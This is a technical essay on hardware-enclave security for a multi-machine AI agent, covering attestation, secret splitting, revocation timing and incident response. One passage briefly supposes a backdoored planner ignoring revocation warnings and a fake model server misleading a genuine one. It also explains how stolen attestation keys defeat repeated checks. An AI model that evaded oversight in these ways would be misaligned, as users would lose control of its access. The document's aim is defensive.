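Designers of multi-vendor systems usually assume that different types of TEE are unlikely to be broken at the same time. *TeeRollup* (2024), a design for processing blockchain transactions, argues that compromising all of them is nearly impossible because different architectures are hard to breach simultaneously and manufacturers fix flaws promptly. *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that each type of TEE hardware requires its own exploit.

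The attacks from Foreshadow to SKYFALL support this for software, since none of the software attacks among them worked against both Intel and AMD. But the physical attacks Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all affected both. The argument from prompt repair doesn't apply to these physical attacks either, because AMD and Intel both put them out of scope.

Even a small common cause removes most of the benefit. Suppose that each server still fails with probability 2%, but that a quarter of this risk, 0.5%, comes from something that breaks both. The chance that both are broken is then

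$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0151^2 \approx 0.0052$$

which is 0.52%, about 13 times the figure for independent failures.

Choosing two operators probably protects against interposers better than choosing two vendors. The same technician can reach both an Intel server and an AMD server if they are in the same room. If the servers are in two different companies' data centres, an attacker would have to get inside both.

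#### When honest answers differ

Agreement is hard to check when the component is a language model. Bodea and colleagues note that AI agents behave non-deterministically, so two honest servers can give different answers to the same prompt. The planner could compare only the proposed actions and ignore the wording, but the servers might still choose different reasonable actions. If they agreed on 90% of steps (another invented figure), a 50-step task would run without a disagreement only about 0.5% of the time. Ignoring small differences would reduce the false alarms, but a compromised server could then make small changes undetected.

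Replication suits the sub-agent better. Two machines that compile the same code in a controlled environment can produce identical files, and the planner can compare their hashes. Blockchain systems also rely on reproducible results. *Cloak* (2021), a design for confidential blockchain transactions, would accept a message only if at least $2f+1$ TEEs had signed it, where $f$ bounds the number of faulty ones. *Cloak* claims that integrity and confidentiality would both survive the corruption of one type of TEE. Counting signatures can protect integrity, but it doesn't protect a secret that every signer can read. Xu and colleagues note that if each TEE stores a full copy of a password, an attacker needs to break only one to get it.

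### Splitting a key among vendors

Secret sharing avoids the copies. It divides a key into shares so that a set number of them reveals the key and any smaller number reveals nothing. A small example shows how. Let the key be 42, and hide it as the starting value of a line with a random slope:

$$f(x) = 42 + 7x$$

An Intel machine gets the share $f(1)=49$, an AMD machine gets $f(2)=56$ and a machine from a third vendor gets $f(3)=63$. Any two points determine the line and hence the key. One point is consistent with every possible key. (Real schemes calculate with remainders modulo a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

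If each machine independently has a 2% chance of being broken, an attacker has about a 0.12% chance of getting two of the three shares. The messaging service Signal uses such a system, SVR3, to protect the secrets people use to recover their accounts. According to Xu and colleagues, SVR3 spreads the shares across SGX, AMD's SEV and Amazon's Nitro, and across different cloud providers.

An attacker might steal one share in March and another in June. TeeDAO is designed for services that run for months or years, so it renews the shares periodically. In the example, the machines could add a random line that starts at zero, such as $5x$. The key would still be 42, but the new shares would be 54, 66 and 78. An attacker who combined the old 49 with the new 66 would get a line that starts at 32 instead of 42.

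TeeDAO links this renewal to attestation. When a vendor's revocation list shows that a machine is no longer trustworthy, the other machines vote to remove it and give new shares to those that remain. TeeDAO deals with a compromised component more directly than the other recent designs. Xu and colleagues note that attestation can identify which machines may continue, but it can't by itself protect a secret that an earlier break has exposed. Their design assumes that vendors eventually announce the vulnerabilities and that the attacker doesn't get enough shares before the next renewal.

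A committee's security also depends on who makes its machines. Xu and colleagues tested TeeDAO on SGX, TDX and CSV, a TEE made by the Chinese chip company Hygon. SGX and TDX both depend on Intel's PCK, so the three types of TEE rely on only two manufacturers' roots. A committee that tolerates $t$ corrupted machines has $3t+1$ members, and any $t+1$ shares reveal the key. With two or three manufacturers, at least one must supply $t+1$ or more machines, so a flaw that exposed all of that manufacturer's machines would reveal the key. To prevent this, the committee would need at least four manufacturers whose products fail independently.

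#### What key splitting leaves exposed

The agent could use a split key to sign changes to the code repository, because the machines can produce a signature jointly without assembling the key. A mailbox password is harder to protect because the mail server requires the whole password. Some component has to assemble it, and an attacker who breaks that component can read it. Splitting the key also doesn't help if the planner is fake and the machines sign whatever it requests.

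Splitting a key also doesn't protect the prompts, because the model server has to read them as ordinary text. In principle, several machines could run the model on shares of the prompt, a technique called secure multi-party computation. Xu and colleagues report that TeeDAO adds at most 18% overhead to this technique, even for machine learning. But Forough and colleagues put the overhead of the technique itself at a factor of 100 to 10,000, which is too slow for an interactive model with billions of parameters.

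### A verdict for each component

Most designs for attesting a whole agent assume that the hardware is sound. In Omega, Bodea and colleagues combine the measurements of an agent's code, model, adapters and tools into one attested identity, which other agents can check before they cooperate with it. They assume that the confidential-computing hardware works correctly, exclude physical and side-channel attacks, and don't defend against components compromised after validation. Their design therefore doesn't address whether the combined identity can still be trusted after a chip it depends on fails. TrustMee also assumes that attestation is sound. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for reasoning about chains of agents that accounts for revocation.

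A single pass or fail is of little use after a break. If the sub-agent's processor turns out to be compromised, a relying party with one combined verdict has to reject the whole agent or ignore the problem. It needs to know what each component's result depended on. For the example agent, a verifier could report something like this:

| Component | Root of trust | What the verifier checked | Who could still defeat it |
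|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | AMD's root for Zen 5 | Firmware has the current fixes; chip is listed for this role | Someone who can open this server |
| Model server | Intel's root, and NVIDIA's for the GPU | Status under early collateral; chip is listed for this role | Someone who can open this server |
| Sub-agent | AMD's root for Milan | Firmware version, which proves little on Milan | Someone who has controlled the host and its firmware |
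| Key-release service | Intel's root, shared with the model server | Status under early collateral; chip is listed for this role | Someone who can open this server |

For each row, the verifier should also give the exact firmware version, the chip identifier, the date of the collateral, the time of the evidence and how much of the software the measurement covers. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation: the hardware, the firmware, the guest's operating system kernel and the remaining software. According to the paper, basic deployments concentrate on the first two and describe only the state at launch. A pass at those levels is little evidence of which planner is running.

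Parts of such a report already exist. *Composable Attestation* (2026) proposes separate proofs for a language model's execution environment, hardware, weights and software libraries. TrustMee issues its results in a standard format with a set of ratings instead of one verdict. It adds a hash of the code that checked the evidence and, where available, the code signer's key. If someone later finds a bug in the checking code, a relying party can tell which results to discard.

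The relying party also needs to know what each component could see. Thijsman and colleagues describe a manifest that lists a confidential VM's components, the data channels allowed between them and the outputs they may release. The manifest is part of the attestation evidence, and nobody can change it while the VM runs. Their design covers components inside a single VM, but a similar manifest for an agent spread over several machines would let a verifier apply the rules about secrets and authority automatically. An attacker who can forge the attestation evidence can forge the manifest too.

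Somebody has to collect the separate results. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang et al., 2026), an IETF working-group draft, describes ways for several verifiers to assess one complex system together. An earlier IETF version includes a hierarchy, with a lead verifier above the verifiers for individual components, and a cascade. But *RATS Security Considerations* (Sardar, 2026) lists multiple verifiers among the parts of attestation specifications that are detrimental to security. A lead verifier concentrates risk because a false verdict from it affects every component. It could reduce that risk by passing on the component verifiers' signed results unchanged, so that the relying party can check them itself.

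With separate results, the user can respond in proportion to the failure. When she learns that the sub-agent's Milan chip is compromised, she can change the repository password, discard the test results and move the sub-agent to a newer processor. Meanwhile, the planner can keep sorting her email, provided it hasn't acted on any of the sub-agent's output.

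## How a long-running agent learns that a component has failed

A verifier usually checks evidence at one moment, such as when a connection opens or when the key-release service releases a password. The agent in the example then works for days relying on that check. If somebody announces on the third day that the sub-agent's processor is broken, the sub-agent still has its repository password and an open connection to the planner, and the planner has saved three days of the sub-agent's results.

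The IETF draft *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that evidence collected when a connection opens reflects only that moment, so it can't guarantee that the machine will stay trustworthy until the connection closes. Ordinary logins had the same problem. According to the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, sessions often last days or weeks, and services that relied on another organisation's login system had no way to receive security updates after the user logged in.

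Asking a component for new evidence can reveal that it has changed, for instance because its operator restarted it with different software. New evidence doesn't reveal that researchers have published an attack on the component's chip, because the chip hasn't changed. The agent has to learn about the attack from someone else, such as the researchers, the vendor or the operator.

### What a second attestation can reveal

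To repeat an attestation, the verifier sends a new nonce and the component returns a new report. The verifier checks the report against the vendor's latest collateral, so a firmware version that passed an earlier check may fail a later one.

Changes inside a running virtual machine are harder to detect, because the launch measurement stays the same. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can help. IMA hashes files as software in the virtual machine opens them, logs each hash and adds it to a register that accepts additions but no deletions. On TDX, this is one of the runtime measurement registers. On SEV-SNP, it can belong to a virtual TPM that runs inside the guest but can't be altered by the guest's operating system. The verifier compares the log with the register, then checks each file against a policy, which can reject known malware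 or a library version with a severe flaw. But IMA records only files, so an intruder who alters only the memory of a running program leaves no entry in the log.

An attacker could also change a setting just after one check and restore it before the next. Mihalcea and colleagues conclude that frequent attestation can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. For important actions, they propose checking when the agent requests the action instead of on a schedule. An AI agent would have to present fresh evidence of its current capabilities, policy settings and permissions before a payment, a configuration change or a privileged command. In the example, the code repository could require this evidence from the planner before accepting a change.

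The protocols for repeating attestation during a connection are unfinished. One IETF draft describes how to carry attestation exchanges over a connection that is already open, without modifying TLS. Another, on attestation during the TLS handshake, now also covers attesting again afterwards. A critical document from the IETF (2026) notes that the second draft extends an earlier one, since withdrawn, that was provably vulnerable.

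Attestation checks can't detect a stolen attestation key, however often they run, because the thief can use it to sign each new nonce. After a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery, a thief who stole an Intel provisioning certification key (PCK) has to steal his server's new key, but a thief who has the root seed of an AMD Milan processor can derive the new key from that seed.

| What has gone wrong | What a new report shows |
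|---|---|
| The operator went back to old firmware | An old version number |
| The operator restarted the component with different software | A different measurement |
| Somebody replaced a file in the running machine | The change, if runtime measurements cover that file |
| Somebody read a password from the component's memory | Nothing unusual |
| A forger made genuine hardware sign a false measurement | The expected measurement |
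| An impostor is using a stolen attestation key | Whatever measurement the impostor chose |

Frequent checks also reduce privacy if an outside company runs the verifier. Mihalcea and colleagues warn that such a company can see which machines a relying party deals with, and when.

### A network that attests every 72 minutes

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, published in July 2026, describes a working system with frequent checks. The company Manifold Labs runs a network called Targon, which rents out confidential VMs on servers that belong to other people. The server owners are anonymous, and the design assumes that they may be malicious. Each virtual machine therefore attests again about every 72 minutes, or 20 times a day:

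1. A validator, one of the network's checking nodes, sends the virtual machine a nonce.
2. The virtual machine gets a report on its GPUs and returns it inside a TDX quote, together with the nonce.
3. The validator forwards the quote to a key broker, which has Intel's verification service check it.
4. The broker compares the measurements with the expected values and checks the GPU report.

If any check fails, the network immediately marks the machine offline and moves its work to other machines. A change that attestation can detect would go unnoticed for up to 72 minutes, or 36 on average if it happens at a random time.

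This works against an owner who restarts his server with altered software, but an owner who steals the server's PCK could answer all 20 daily challenges from an unprotected machine. The threat model gives the owner full physical control of the machine but assumes that he can't forge attestation signatures. Chuang and colleagues had shown nine months earlier that someone with physical control can forge them.

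The broker also records the network address from which a virtual machine first attests and rejects later attempts from any other address. This makes it harder to copy the machine to another location, but it doesn't stop the dishonest owner, who is already at the recorded address. Marking a machine offline doesn't take back the disk encryption key that the broker released at startup, or anything else the owner may have read.

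### How news arrives from outside

The simplest method is polling, in which the verifier downloads the vendor's data at regular intervals. Software can read Intel's version table and revocation lists, so the verifier can automatically start rejecting evidence from a bad version or a revoked chip. AMD also publishes a revocation list, but for many of its recent fixes it specified a minimum firmware version or a report bit in a bulletin, and someone has to copy that rule into the verifier's policy. For an NVIDIA GPU, the verifier queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

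Verifiers keep copies of this data to save time. Intel's collateral typically expires after 30 days, so a verifier that uses each copy until it expires can be a month behind. Downloading more often shortens the delay, but the verifier also needs a rule for when the vendor's server doesn't respond. Anyone who can block the verifier's traffic can hide a revocation if the verifier keeps using old data, or stop the agent if it rejects all evidence. One compromise is to let the agent keep its existing access for a fixed time but give it no new secrets.

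#### Credentials that run out

Short-lived credentials limit the damage without anyone having to send a warning. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for AI agents. The issuer checks the agent's condition before issuing a credential and again at each renewal. This check can include TEE evidence, and a high-risk deployment may require several independent signals. If the issuer learns that the agent's processor is no longer acceptable, it doesn't renew the credential, and the old one soon expires.

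Kasselman and colleagues present this as an alternative to explicit revocation. They also argue that automatic renewal removes the risk of downtime from expired credentials, which seems too optimistic. An agent that can't reach the issuer to renew its credentials will lose access when they expire, even if the agent itself is working properly.

The method also depends on the services that the agent uses, since an ordinary mailbox password, for example, doesn't expire after an hour. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys (long-lived codes that give a program access to a service) an antipattern, partly because the keys are hard to replace. For older systems, they suggest that the agent exchange its main credential for one that those systems accept. Their proposal is still a draft, which the IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted.

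#### Judging old evidence again

A verifier that keeps the evidence it accepted can re-evaluate that evidence whenever new collateral arrives, without contacting the component, which may no longer exist.

Searching stored evidence can expose an impostor who has since left. Suppose a thief poses as the model server on Tuesday, using the PCK from a second-hand machine. On Friday, Intel learns of the theft and revokes that machine's certificate. If the planner asks for new evidence on Friday, the real model server may answer and pass. But Tuesday's quote came with the certificate that is now revoked, so the search shows that the planner wasn't talking to the real model server that day. This is only possible if the verifier saved the evidence itself and not just the result "passed".

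An operator's own revocation list, like the one in Sakurai's TEE Anchor, can provide earlier warning than the vendor's.

#### Notices that arrive without asking

Verifiers could also subscribe to updates instead of polling for them. *Attestation Event Stream Subscription* (Birkholz, Voit and Pan, 2026) proposes this for network devices such as routers, because a verifier that polls for evidence may learn of a change too late.

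The verifier subscribes by sending a nonce and a list of the TPM registers to monitor. The device replies with a signed TPM quote and can also send a history of changes since it started. When one of those registers changes later, the device sends the change and, within a few seconds, a new quote. If nothing changes, it still sends quotes at regular intervals, so the verifier can treat a missing quote as a warning.

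The verifier doesn't supply a new nonce for each message, so it needs another way to tell whether a quote is recent. A TPM 2.0 chip signs its clock reading, which the verifier compares with the time on its own clock. The TPM standard allows the chip's clock to drift by up to 15%, or nine minutes in an hour, although many chips drift less.

The IESG (2026), which approves IETF standards, asked for final comments on the proposal by 13 April. Birkholz and colleagues' event stream covers changes in the device itself, so it wouldn't report that a vendor has revoked a chip.

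The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is better suited to that. It lets one organisation send security notices to others that have subscribed. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the messages. One message reports that a session is no longer valid. In an example from the OpenID Foundation (2025), the reason given is that the user's device "is no longer compliant". If the planner's chip failed, a verifier could send this message to the mail server, which could then end the planner's session.

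API Evangelist, a site that catalogues API standards, reports that both standards became final in September 2025. It also says that, under the use Kasselman and colleagues propose, any participant may subscribe and should drop its cached access tokens when it receives a revocation.

The remaining work is to make products interoperate. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers messages about revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in device compliance, but its review has to start again after a round of corrections. None of these messages is specific to TEEs, so somebody would have to run a service that receives notice that Intel has revoked a certificate and reports that the affected device no longer complies.

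| Source of news | Delay | Who has to act | If the source is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's tables and lists | Until the verifier replaces its cached copy | Vendor and verifier; for AMD, often also a person who edits the policy | The verifier uses old data or rejects all evidence |
| Short-lived credentials | Until the current credential expires | Credential issuer | The agent loses access |
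| Stored evidence | The same as for the collateral used to judge it | Whoever kept the evidence | The old verdict stands |
| Operator's revocation list | Until the verifier downloads the new list | Operator and verifier | The verifier uses the old list or rejects all evidence |
| Event stream from a device | Seconds | Device and verifier | The verifier notices the silence |
| Shared Signals message | Little, once the sender knows | Sender and each recipient | The recipient carries on as before |

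As the last row shows, notices and short-lived credentials work well together because a notice can end access within moments, and the credential still expires if the notice never arrives.

### Adding up the exposure window

The time during which an attacker can exploit a broken component is, at worst, the sum of six periods:

$$W = U + E + V + C + R + L$$

- $U$ is the time between the attacker's first use of the flaw and somebody's report of it to the vendor.
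- $E$ is the embargo, the time between that report and public disclosure.
- $V$ is the time the vendor then takes to change the data that verifiers download.
- $C$ is the longest time for which a verifier uses a cached copy of that data.
- $R$ is the interval between attestations.
- $L$ is the lifetime of a credential issued just before the check that fails.

The attack on EPYC Milan gives a real value for $E$. Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first set the embargo to end on 24 February, then asked to extend it to 12 May because the attack also affected its Threadripper PRO processors. The embargo therefore lasted 126 days.

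The table compares a verifier that checks occasionally with one that checks often. Of the last three periods, 72 minutes is Targon's interval and the other two are invented. The table is also based on the provisional assumption that AMD's data changed on the day of disclosure.

| Period | Occasional checks | Frequent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Use before the report ($U$) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Embargo ($E$) | 126 days | 126 days |
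| Vendor's data ($V$) | 0 | 0 |
| Cached collateral ($C$) | 30 days | 1 hour |
| Attestation interval ($R$) | 1 day | 72 minutes |
| Credential lifetime ($L$) | 7 days | 1 hour |
| Total, excluding $U$ | 164 days | 126 days and 3.2 hours |

The second verifier attests 20 times as often and uses fresher collateral and shorter-lived credentials. Together, these differences reduce the known exposure by only 23%, or about 38 days. AMD's extension of the embargo added 77 days.

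The last two periods overlap if an issuer grants a credential only when a check succeeds. The credential then expires $L$ after that check, regardless of when the next check happens.

For Milan, the assumption that $V$ is zero is far too optimistic. No minimum version excludes someone who has the root seed, so a person has to decide to stop accepting Milan. A verifier that waits for AMD's data to resolve the problem could wait indefinitely.

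The 126-day figure also needs qualifying, because MilanLaunchy alone yields only the key for an old firmware version. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, which extracts the seed, on 8 April, 34 days before the embargo ended. Nobody knows whether anyone else had found BadFuse earlier, and that uncertainty is part of $U$.

With Intel, the choice of collateral can matter more than the attestation interval. Standard collateral makes $V$ about 365 days, no matter how often the verifier attests. Early collateral removes that delay.

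The embargo is also long compared with an agent's working life. Suppose that many users start five-day tasks at evenly spaced times. Of the tasks that run for at least part of a 126-day embargo, only about 4% are still running when it ends:

$$\frac{5}{126+5} \approx 0.04$$

The other users learn of the problem after their agents have finished. They can respond only if they kept the evidence and a record of what each component did.

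### Responding to bad news

The parties that grant access, such as the key-release service, the mail server and the repository, have to enforce the response to a failure, because the failed component could undermine it. A backdoored planner could ignore a warning, and a fake model server could mislead a genuine planner into treating the warning as a mistake. Kasselman and colleagues also insist that a language model should never have access to the agent's credentials. A program outside the model can then cut off access, whatever the model writes.

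The order of the steps matters:

1. Stop sending the component prompts, files and secrets, and stop acting on its output.
2. Revoke every credential that anyone issued on the strength of its evidence, and end the sessions opened with those credentials.
3. Replace the passwords and keys that it could have read.
4. Find the stored memories and results that depended on it.
5. Decide whether the agent should halt or continue with less authority.

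If the key-release service replaced a password before cutting off the failed component, it might send the new password to the attacker. The new password has to come from a part of the system that is still secure. If the key-release service has failed, the user should change her passwords from her own computer. She should also end all existing sessions, because some services leave people logged in after a password change.

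Changing a key doesn't protect data the attacker has already read. If the attacker copied the user's email or source code, the user can find out what the attacker had access to and warn the people affected, but can't get the data back. The user also can't unsend a message that the agent sent based on false information.

#### Tracing what the component touched

An agent's memory makes the fourth step harder. Suppose that on Tuesday the sub-agent reports that a change to the login code has passed its tests. The planner merges the change and saves a note that the login code passed its tests and is finished. On Wednesday it combines that note with ten others in a summary, and on Thursday it uses the summary to write a letter to a customer. If the sub-agent was an impostor, the note, the summary and the letter are all in doubt, although only the note mentions the tests.

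The planner could record with each memory which component produced it, what evidence that component had presented and which earlier memories went into it. An investigator could then start with the broken component and trace which memories depend on it. Without these records, the user may have to discard everything the agent has written since the component joined.

She also has to choose the date from which to distrust results. The disclosure date is too late, because the attacker may have been active before and during the embargo. For Milan, an attacker could have taken the seed whenever he controlled the host, so every result from that chip is suspect. Restoring the agent's memory from a backup works only if the backup predates the compromise.

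Some results are easy to recheck. The user can rerun the tests on another machine and keep the change if it passes. A plan or summary from a fake model server is harder to judge, since a second model might reasonably produce a different one.

#### Reissuing certificates

A break can also invalidate certificates that a TEE issued long before the agent started. For example, Imamura's system lets a company prove something about a secret program without publishing the code. A build service in a TEE compiles the source code and certifies that it produced a program with a particular measurement. An audit service in another TEE examines the same source and certifies the result. A customer who trusts both certificates can connect the running program's measurement to the audit.

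The company obtains the certificates once and shows them to every customer, so they contain no nonce. They record only a completed computation, but they depend on the TCB version of the machine that issued them. If a TCB recovery leads the vendor to revoke that version, the certificates fail verification, and the company has to repeat the computation on a repaired machine.

An audit is fairly simple to repeat, though it may be expensive if it needs GPUs, for example to test whether a language model resists injected instructions. Repeating an audit may also give a different result. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, can find a fault on the second run that it missed on the first.

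Repeating a build can disrupt a running agent. Compiling the same source twice doesn't always produce identical files, and if the new program has a different measurement, the new certificate doesn't match the running copy. The company then has to deploy the new program, and the planner might have to restart mid-task because of a flaw in the machine that compiled it, even though its own processor is sound. Imamura notes that a reproducible build, which gives the same output every time, avoids this.

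A certificate without a nonce doesn't prove when the hardware signed it, so after a key theft a customer can't tell genuine certificates from later forgeries. Imamura suggests that companies could record their certificates in a public, timestamped ledger. An entry from before the theft would be good evidence that a certificate is genuine, if the date of the theft is known. He also recommends that a neutral party host the build and audit services, because a company that hosted its own machines could use TEE.fail to forge a favourable audit.

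### False alarms and the cost of halting

An agent that halts at every failed check will often halt for no good reason. Suppose a verifier checks four components 20 times a day for five days, which makes 400 checks. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.999^{400} \approx 0.33$$

so a third of the tasks would stop. Repeating a failed check at once would almost eliminate accidental failures that are independent of each other. It wouldn't help during an outage at the vendor's service, when both attempts would fail.

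Vendors' mistakes also cause false alarms. For example, Intel's table for TCB-R 19 wrongly listed a BIOS update as required for some servers. Under Targon's address rule, any change to a server's network address, even a harmless one, makes its virtual machine permanently inaccessible, and the owner has to request a new one. An agent that kept its only copy of its memory there would lose it.

Halting is also disruptive when the alarm is real. An agent that stops halfway through reorganising a repository may leave it unusable, and one that stops answering urgent email may miss a deadline. Limiting the agent's authority is often less disruptive. The agent could continue to read and draft but leave sending and merging to the user.

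Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker is exploiting the flaw, and that the attacker could do $50,000 of further damage if the agent continued unchanged. The expected loss from continuing is $500, so halting is better if it costs $200. Now suppose that removing the agent's power to send and merge would reduce the possible damage to $5,000. The expected loss falls to $50, and restricting the agent is better than halting it if the restriction costs less than $150. These figures are invented, and the probability would be hard to estimate. It should be low when a new flaw affects thousands of well-guarded servers, and close to 100% when the stored evidence contains a certificate whose key is known to be stolen.

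The restriction has to match the failure. Removing the planner's permission to send email helps little if a fake model server is still reading every prompt. In that case, the planner has to stop using that server, and halt if it has no other model.
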